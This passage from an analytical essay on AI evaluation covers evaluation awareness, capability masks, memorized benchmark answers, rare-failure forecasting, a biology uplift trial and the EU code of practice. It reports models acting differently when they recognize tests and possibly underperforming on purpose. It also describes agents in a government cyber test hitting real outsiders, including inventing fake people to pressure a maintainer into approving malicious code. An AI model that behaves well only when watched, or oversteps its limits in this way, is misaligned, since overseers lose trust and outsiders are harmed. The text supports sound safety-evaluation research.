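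Testers can make the same comparison by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a model does badly on a chemistry test, and the tester suspects four causes.

| Suspected cause | What the tester changes | Is it a mask? |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses questions that sound dangerous | Asks about harmless compounds that require the same chemistry | Yes, though it is inside the model |
| Answers must follow an exact format | Accepts any clear answer | Partly, since the model finds the answer but presents it wrongly |
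| Each question comes with ten pages of irrelevant text | Removes the text | Yes, if the test is only about chemistry |
| The grader rejects correct answers | Asks chemists to mark the answers again | No, because the model succeeded |

The faulty grader misrecords what the model did, like an assistant who writes "unbroken" next to a shattered glass. The score is as wrong as if the grader had interfered with the model, but the remedy is to repair the grader rather than change the prompt.

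Refusals also fit the analogy less well because the packing is outside the glass, while a trained tendency to refuse is in the model's weights. Turyn thinks something internal can interfere with a capacity, as being drunk does for people, while Sungho Choi denies that internal masks exist. Testers can make the comparison without settling whether they exist, but they have to decide which capability they are testing. If a company needs a model that can find chemical data in long reports, for example, coping with ten pages of text is part of the capability.

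### Supplying the missing steps

A model may also fail a task because it got an earlier step wrong. For example, someone putting photographs of an event in order may understand the sequence but misjudge where the camera was. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method for separating these causes and reports tests of 12 models that accept images or video as well as text.

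They divided ten tasks into 46 smaller ones and recorded which depended on which. For each smaller task X, they measured

Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a)).

Here X = 1 means the model succeeds, and A is the state of X's prerequisites, all the earlier steps it depends on. The tester sets A by adding correct answers to those steps to the prompt, adding incorrect ones, or adding nothing. As in the causal account of dispositions, "do" means someone sets the value from outside. The next table gives average success rates.

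| Type of task | Nothing added | Correct prerequisites | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | 51% |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% | 25% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% | 28% |
| Cognitive | 41% | 72% | 54% |

The models did worst on the cognitive tasks when they had no help, but these tasks had the second-highest success rate when the models were given correct prerequisites. More than half of the apparent reasoning failures had come from mistakes in earlier steps. Most of the spatial and temporal errors remained, so they are better evidence of a missing capability.

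The method also measures how much a single prerequisite matters. If success is p₀ with nothing added and p₁ when the tester supplies one prerequisite, the share of failures that this repairs is

S = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

In one example, supplying one step raised success on the final task from 27% to 65%, which removed 52% of the failures (S = 0.38 / 0.73). That step was not the one that was hardest for the model on its own. On average, supplying only the most useful prerequisite gave 84% of the improvement from supplying all of them. A developer who trained a model on its weakest step could therefore miss most of the benefit.

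*Incorrect* prerequisites made all 12 models worse at perception and spatial tasks, as expected, but ten of the models did better on cognitive tasks with wrong answers in the prompt than with no prerequisites. Perhaps the added questions show a model how to divide up the problem, even when the answers given are wrong. If so, they also account for part of the improvement from correct prerequisites, and 54% is too high an estimate of the share of errors caused by getting earlier steps wrong.

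Whether the earlier steps mask anything depends on which capability the tester wants to measure. If a model misjudges camera positions, those errors may hide an ability to put events in order, but they don't hide an ability to do the whole task, because the model doesn't have one.

### How often models recognize a test

Some tests affect the behaviour they are meant to measure because the model recognizes them as tests. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The term means that the model can distinguish tests from real use, and need not imply consciousness. Researchers measure it by asking the model whether it is being tested, looking for remarks about testing in its written reasoning, or examining its activations.

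Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used the first method in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a record, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a working product. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because a question that worked well for one could be nearly useless for another.

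Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest in that family. The scores are closer to upper limits on spontaneous recognition than to measurements of it, because a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the question otherwise. They are also reliable only if the models answered honestly.

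The other measures give very different numbers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the models mentioned a test without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Someone who only read the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer one recognized fewer tests.

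Training can greatly change how often a model mentions tests. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* tracked the rate in an open model and found that it was about 1% in pre-training. The rate rose when the model learned from example answers, fell sharply when it learned from comparisons between answers, and rose again when it learned from automatically checked tasks.

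Many open models seldom mention testing. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned it less than 5% of the time in every condition. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found no sign of this in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test. But in all six models they examined, activations could be used to tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. The prompts with the most test-like activations were not reliably the ones where a model mentioned a test.

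Reading a model's activations isn't yet a dependable alternative. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They could then tell from each conversation whether the model had probably recognized a test. They tried three families of methods for reading the model's activations, and none consistently predicted the sign better than chance.

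### What recognition does to behaviour

A model can recognize every test and still behave the same way in all of them. To see what else is needed, suppose a model takes a share h of tests for tests, and mistakes a share f of real interactions for tests. It does something harmful at rate t when it takes the situation for a test, and at rate r when it doesn't. The harmful rate in real use then exceeds the rate in tests by

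(h − f)(r − t).

Suppose a model takes 80% of tests and 20% of real use to be tests, and behaves harmfully 1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 5% of the time when it thinks it isn't. Its harmful rate will be 1.8% in tests and 4.2% in real use. The difference disappears if the model can't tell tests from real use, or if it behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* measures something close to how well models can tell the two apart, but not whether their behaviour depends on it.

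One way to measure the second factor is to change the model's activations. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing much less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that its good behaviour in tests partly depended on recognizing them, though suppressing features may also have effects that never occur in ordinary use.

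Another way is to vary how the prompt describes the situation. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests in several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Describing the situation as hypothetical made little difference on average, but it raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model, Qwen2-7B.

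In a separate experiment, Nayan and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model 2,587 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the situation was real or hypothetical. The model refused outright in 16.5% of the real cases and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones, but it complied about equally often in both. Ambiguous answers replaced most of the missing refusals, so the lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean the model was less cautious.

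The effect also depends on how the model interprets the test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its limits. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model may try to pass a test, or may comply more readily because nothing real seems to be at stake. Recognizing a test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. It can also distort capability tests, because a model may deliberately underperform.

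Donnelly and colleagues note that some researchers have found only small effects on behaviour. Even so, the problem has already affected decisions about safety. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model mentioned testing so often that the results would be unreliable.

### Fink, mask or sensitivity to being watched?

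Recognizing a test isn't a fink in the strict sense, because a conversation leaves a model's weights as they were, whereas Martin's device changes the wire. An assistant with a memory comes closer to a finkish case. If it saves a lesson from the first test question and uses it on the rest, the test has changed the system. Turyn explains that the distinction matters for prediction because a thing that has lost a disposition won't show it next time, while a masked disposition may reappear as soon as the mask is gone.

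If recognising a test masks a harmful propensity, the model has that propensity all along, even though its behaviour in the test conceals it. Testers should then remove every sign of a test and treat the resulting rate of harmful behaviour as the true one. The Sonnet experiment fits this approach. But the approach assumes that a model's behaviour when it sees no sign of a test is more truly its own than its behaviour when it does.

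The model can also be described like a driver who slows down only near speed cameras. The driver has one disposition, to drive at a speed that depends on whether he sees a camera, so there is no need to ask whether the cameras hide his real speed. Voudouris and colleagues would describe the model in the same way, because they count signs of oversight as incentives. The watched and unwatched rates are both points on the model's response curve, and a tester should report both.

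The two descriptions can agree about what the model would do in every situation, so an experiment may not distinguish them. But they suggest different precautions. Someone who thinks of a mask will concentrate on making tests indistinguishable from real use, while someone who thinks of a response curve will also ask whether visible monitoring in real use would improve the model's behaviour there, as more cameras would slow the driver.

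The results from Nayan and colleagues count against the idea that models simply behave better when watched, because "this is real" had about the same effect as "a grader will assess this". Perhaps both phrases make a request seem more serious. A tester could check by comparing prompts that mention real consequences, a grader, both or neither.

Sensitivity to observation is easier to see in a model that researchers built to have it. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* describes a model trained to believe that it should use type hints, which are harmless notes in computer code, during tests. It used them about 70% of the time in tests and 12% in ordinary use, so neither number alone describes the model well.

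### Memorized answers and shortcuts

A language model that has memorized test answers is more like Ryle's parrot than the styrofoam dish. The Hater of Styrofoam was outside the dish he tore apart, but the memorized answers come from the model's own weights, and the model really is disposed to give them. It imitates the capability only in the sense that the tester mistakes one disposition for another.

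Shortcuts can have the same effect without any memorized answers. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), the linguists Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen studied models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. In standard test items, a sentence that reuses the first sentence's words often follows from it. They wrote items that break this pattern. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" doesn't imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", though the first sentence contains every word of the second. Models that had done well on a standard test mostly did far worse than chance on these items.

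Tests of evaluation awareness have the same weakness. Nayan and colleagues compared results on ordinary records with results on prompts whose format didn't match their purpose. Some looked like benchmark questions but came from real use, and others were casually worded tests. One version of Gemma 2 scored 0.68 on the ordinary records but only 0.51 on the mismatched prompts, about what guessing would give, because it had been recognizing the format of benchmark questions. High scores on ordinary records alone, including those from *EvalDetectBench*, may therefore partly reflect format.

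SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, gives a model the code of a real program and a description of a bug, then uses hidden tests to check whether the model's fix works. An audit published by OpenAI in February 2026 found that models had seen some of the problems in training and that some of the hidden tests reject correct solutions.

These faults push scores in opposite directions, so they can cancel out. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems without relying on memorized solutions. Hidden tests reject 12 of its correct solutions, and it reproduces memorized solutions to 12 problems that it couldn't otherwise solve. Its score of 60% is right, but 24 of the individual results misrepresent what it can solve.

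Overly specific tests and memorized solutions can also combine to reverse a ranking. If a hidden test requires a function name that the description of the fault never mentions, a good programmer who has never seen the original repair will almost certainly fail, while a model that has memorized it will pass. Success on such problems is evidence of exposure in training, and failure provides almost no information about skill.

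### What testers do about it

The most direct protection against memorized answers is to use problems written after a model's training ended. Such problems take a lot of work to produce, and they lose this advantage for later models that have trained on them. An easier method is to alter existing problems, for example by changing the names and numbers. If a model had memorized the original answers, its score should fall.

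The altered problems may be harder, so a tester needs a comparison. Suppose a new model's score falls from 80% to 65% on the altered version, while the score of an older model, trained before the test came out, falls from 60% to 55%. The older model can't have memorized the originals, so the alteration probably lowers scores by about 5 points. Exposure in training could explain the other 10 or so points of the new model's drop, provided the alteration makes the problems harder by the same amount for both models.

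The usual response to evaluation awareness is to make tests more realistic. Harding and Sharadin call a test's resemblance to actual use *ecological validity*. When the UK AI Security Institute ran real tasks in software it had built for realistic testing, models couldn't reliably distinguish the results from records of real use. They could still recognize the Institute's safety scenarios to some extent, perhaps because these require an opportunity for misbehaviour that is rare in ordinary work. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that an implausible task matters more than an unrealistic setting.

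The Institute tested three Anthropic models in these scenarios and found no cases of research sabotage. It warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. A null result therefore applies only to the opportunities the testers thought to include.

To remove masks, testers vary the prompt, allow different answer formats and provide suitable tools. If the model then succeeds, it has the capability, provided that the problems are new to it, the prompt doesn't give away the answer, no shortcut works, and luck is an unlikely explanation. Failure is weaker evidence of inability, because another prompt might have worked, but it becomes stronger as testers rule out particular masks. If a model doesn't refuse, answers in a format it handles well, and still fails when the tester supplies every earlier step, it has probably reached the limit of what it can do. Even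 then, Hu and colleagues can rule out only failures caused by the prerequisites they listed.

Further training is a more powerful way to bring out a capability. A few dozen examples may be enough to teach a model the expected answer format or stop it from refusing. But training changes the weights, so it can create the capability the tester was looking for. In that case, the training works like Martin's electro-fink, which makes a dead wire live just as someone tests it.

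Success after very little training suggests that the model already had the capability, but only if so little training couldn't have taught it. Fifty examples could easily teach a model a simple trick, but hardly organic chemistry. A tester can check by giving the model problems that don't resemble the examples, and by giving the same training to a second model known to lack the skill. If the first model's score rises from 5% to 60% and the second's rises from 5% to 55%, the examples probably taught both models. If the second model stays near 5%, the first probably already had either the skill or an unusual readiness to learn it.

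## Inferring behaviour in conditions that cannot be tested

Even if nothing masked a model's dispositions, testers could not run some of the tests that matter most. They may not ask a model to design a working pathogen or shut down a power grid just to find out whether it can. Other tasks are beyond human skill, so nobody can write the answer key. The tasks in METR's January suite went up to about 30 hours of human work. A company may also test a model only a few thousand times before millions of people use it, and behaviour too rare to appear in the tests may then occur every day.

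On the dispositional account, there is a fact about what the model would do in conditions that cannot be tested, just as there is a fact about whether a glass that nobody strikes would break if struck. Testers have to infer what the model would do from how it behaves in conditions they can set up.

### From harmless tasks to dangerous ones

Voudouris and colleagues propose testing a model on harmless tasks that share the relevant features of a dangerous one, then extrapolating to the dangerous task. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could plan a chemical synthesis that is too dangerous to let it attempt. Chemists rate the synthesis by its number of steps and how specialized the necessary knowledge is. Testers then write harmless synthesis tasks that vary in the same two features, measure how the model's success rate changes with them, and use the dangerous synthesis's ratings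 to predict the model's success rate on it.

Voudouris and colleagues compare this to how engineers estimate a material's tensile strength, which is how hard it can be pulled before it breaks, from its behaviour under safe loads. But engineers have records of past failures. For example, they can press a hard point into a piece of steel, measure the dent and look up the approximate strength in a table based on tests that pulled similar pieces apart. Nobody has a comparable table for pathogens or attacks on power grids. Voudouris and colleagues concede that finding features common to harmless and dangerous tasks is the main scientific challenge.

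The prediction can be wrong even if the ratings are right. If the developer removed texts about dangerous chemicals from the training data, the model may do worse on dangerous syntheses than on harmless ones with the same ratings. If the model has a propensity to refuse dangerous requests, the curve for harmless tasks describes what it could do once someone had trained the refusals away, not how often it would help an ordinary user.

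Testers can check part of the method by leaving out one field of chemistry, predicting the model's success in that field from the others, and then running the test. Zhou and colleagues did something similar with their demand scales, and their predictions became less accurate on benchmarks they had left out. A dangerous task may differ from the harmless ones by more than those benchmarks differed from one another, and nobody can check a prediction about it afterwards.

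Testers can sometimes measure performance directly on tasks beyond human skill, because checking an answer can take much less skill than finding it. For example, a computer can check a thousand-step calculation or a proof written in a formal language. Testers have to extrapolate when nobody can check the answer, as with a twenty-year plan for a national economy.

### Two curves that part after four steps

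Extrapolation also requires choosing a curve of the right shape. Suppose the harmless problems have at most four steps and the dangerous task has 20. The model solves 95% of one-step problems and about 81% of four-step problems. One hypothesis is that it gets each step right independently with probability 0.95, so it solves a d-step problem with probability 0.95^d. Another is that its success rate follows the logistic curve that passes through the same two results.

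| Steps | 0.95 to the power d | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 86% | 88% |
| 4 | 81% | 81% |
| 8 | 66% | 38% |
| 20 | 36% | 0.2% |

Within the tested range, the curves are never more than about two points apart. At 20 steps, one curve predicts that the model will succeed more than a third of the time, and the other predicts that it will almost never succeed. A government could reasonably restrict the model if it relied on the first prediction, and take no action if it relied on the second.

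A tester would need more than 2,000 problems to tell the curves apart reliably at three steps, the tested length at which they differ most. With slightly longer problems, the tester would need far fewer. On 50 harmless eight-step problems, the model should solve about 33 if its errors are independent and about 19 if the logistic curve is right.

If nobody can write longer harmless problems, testers can look at which steps the mistakes happen in. If errors are independent, each extra step introduces a mistake into 5% of the solutions that were correct up to that point. On the logistic curve, that share grows from 3% at the second step to 7% at the fourth, and eventually approaches 39%. The error rate might rise like this if the model lost track of earlier results as a solution got longer. To check, testers could add a long record of completed work to short problems and see whether the model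 makes more errors on the next step.

Both curves could still be wrong. A model that checks its own work might do better than either curve predicts, and a model that can keep only 15 steps in its input would fail every 20-step problem. Results from problems with one to four steps are compatible with both possibilities, so the tester needs some understanding of how the model fails as well as a curve that fits the results.

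### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose a model produces no harmful answers in 300 test runs. By the rule of thumb that Wang and colleagues used for their lower threshold, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 10,000 harmful answers. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without a harmful answer.

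Even that limit holds only if real uses resemble the tests. Suppose 1% of real uses are long sessions in which the model controls someone's computer, and the model does something harmful in 10% of those sessions. That is 1,000 harmful sessions per million uses, and testers who run only short conversations will not see any of them, however many conversations they run.

Counting failures also discards information, because a refusal counts the same whether or not the model nearly gave a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, recover some of this information by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a single answer to that exact query shows the behaviour. Even if the behaviour never occurs in testing, they can calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence by multiplying the probabilities that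 the model gives each token in that sentence.

Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The method therefore forecasts how high those probabilities will get when there are many more queries. It relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

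−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the highest probability is 10⁻⁴. As n grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula implies that it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, to about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. These exponents correspond to probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A tester who collected one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

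Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested this method on Anthropic's models with 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They made forecasts from small samples of the queries and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, they were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

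The forecasts had a smaller advantage over the simpler method when the behaviour was seeking power or avoiding being switched off. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts for ordinary jobs, such as a sales or medical assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions that gave it a chance to do either. When no prompt in the sample had made the model prefer the bad option, the forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

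The probability of one particular sentence also excludes other sentences that give the same information. The researchers instead sampled whole answers from a small model and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half. They tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had sampled, while popular models receive billions of queries.

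Unlike Voudouris and colleagues' proposal, this method needs no theory of which features of a query matter, but it requires future queries to come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people who want harmful answers will adapt their queries to the model, but they did not study how this affects the forecasts.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers can occasionally check how well results from a substitute test carry over to conditions closer to real ones. Language models have outperformed experts on written tests about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, raising concern that they could help novices make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with this skill also help novices do laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

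Researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, access to a laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. The tasks represented stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

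Four of the people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of those without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The trial was too small to estimate the effect more precisely, because so few people in either group succeeded. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

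Partial progress was more informative. People with models reached 21 of the 22 monitored steps more often than people without them, and 69% of them successfully grew cells, compared with 55% of the others. After the trial, the researchers added an analysis combining all the tasks and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For these people and these models, this makes a modest benefit likely and a very large one unlikely.

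Before the results were known, biologists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would succeed without a model and 27% with one. The second figure was clearly too high, since the observed rate with a model was 5.2%, with a confidence interval of about 2% to 13%. But the predicted ratio, a little over two, is within the trial's confidence interval for that ratio, so the forecasters may have been right about how much a model adds.

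The written tests had left out features that mattered in the laboratory. An expert who writes a test question knows what to ask, but a novice may not, or may not notice a bad answer. Models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Forty percent of the people who had access to models never uploaded a photograph to them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

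Voudouris and colleagues object to trials of this kind because the outcome depends even more on the people than on the AI, so it is unclear whose disposition the trial measures. Random assignment partly answers this objection. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, so a difference between them too large to be due to chance must come from access to the models. But the trial still measures a disposition of person and model together, and trained biologists, or novices with more practice at prompting, might gain more or less from the same model.

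The trial was also a stand-in, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the stages as separate tasks. Hong and colleagues therefore caution that the result doesn't show whether participants could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project on their own. They also warn against using the result to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could enable, because newer models specialize in biology and novices' ability to get help from models will probably change.

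### Live internet access

The biology trial suggests that written tests can make models look more dangerous than they are. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had the opposite experience in July 2026, in the cybersecurity runs where agents acted against real people and organizations. It was testing seven models' hacking skills on simulated networks, and had given the models access to the live internet so that they could download tools. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models.

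According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took no such action in a combined 44 runs, which is compatible with an average rate of up to about 7%. The runs weren't fully independent, though. One agent left account details and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them, so the nine runs are weaker evidence about Mythos 5 than nine separate incidents would be.

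In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. In AISI's later tests, GPT-6 Astra used fake identities and supply-chain attacks only within a simulation, but the July runs show that a model can behave similarly when the targets are real.

The cause of the behaviour is less clear. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents also used means that weren't permitted in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought this necessary for models trained to behave well. Testers could use simulated targets to measure how much each factor contributes, separately varying whether an honest solution is possible and whether the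 prompt explicitly prohibits involving outsiders.

The agents targeted real people, though AISI found no resulting harm. The runs were not a sample of ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the model developers' filters and set the models a hacking exercise. AISI also cannot be certain when an agent was treating its surroundings as real. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one agent reasoned that the website it was using was probably genuine, but apparently still took the developers it targeted for part of the exercise. Models may still recognize a test even when its targets are real. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

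### The European code of practice

European regulators rely on judgements about untested conditions when they ask whether a model is safe to release. Developers of the most advanced models can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to assessing a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Affordances are roughly what a model's setting allows it to do, such as using tools.

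The code uses "propensity" more broadly than the dispositional account does. According to the law firm BCLP, the code's examples of propensities include lawlessness, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance, while its examples of capabilities include hacking and evading human oversight. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives hallucination, the tendency to make things up, as another propensity. But a model may make things up more often when questions are harder, so on the dispositional account its hallucination rate partly reflects its capabilities.

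The companies must define measurable levels of each major risk in terms of capabilities, and they may also take propensities into account but do not have to. A company could therefore assign the same level to two equally skilled models, even if one attacks outsiders in a fifth of its runs and the other never does. It would still have to assess propensities elsewhere in its analysis.

Signatories have to estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be. They can express this as a probability or as a label such as "moderate", so a company can satisfy the requirement without measuring a response curve. They also have to add a safety margin that reflects, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been and whether the tests brought out everything the model can do. Records like the biology forecasts could inform this margin, but there are few of them. If a company can't choose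 between the two curves for the 20-step task, its margin has to cover everything from 0.2% to 36%.

Two requirements for elicitation can conflict. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes them as requiring companies to use methods that minimize the risk of underestimating a model and that match the abilities of the people who might misuse it. An expert who spends weeks on prompts will get more out of a model than Hong and colleagues' novices did. A company could report both results, since the expert's result helps to show what is possible and the novices' result helps to show what people like them are likely to achieve.

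Existing tests supply much of the evidence that the code lists, including benchmark results, red-teaming and trials with human participants, but they rarely support a numerical estimate of harm in untested conditions. An example framework that METR (2025) derived from the code commits companies to external validity, meaning that results should hold outside the test. The laboratory trial and the July runs are among the few direct checks of whether results do hold, and both surprised the people who had made predictions or plans.

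The code requires more than tests before release. Companies must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold, and keep gathering information about its capabilities and propensities once people are using it. A harmful behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses would probably not appear in 300 tests, but it would occur about ten times in a million uses, and monitoring could then detect it. Monitoring would come too late to prevent a harm that a single use can cause, such as the release of a pathogen.
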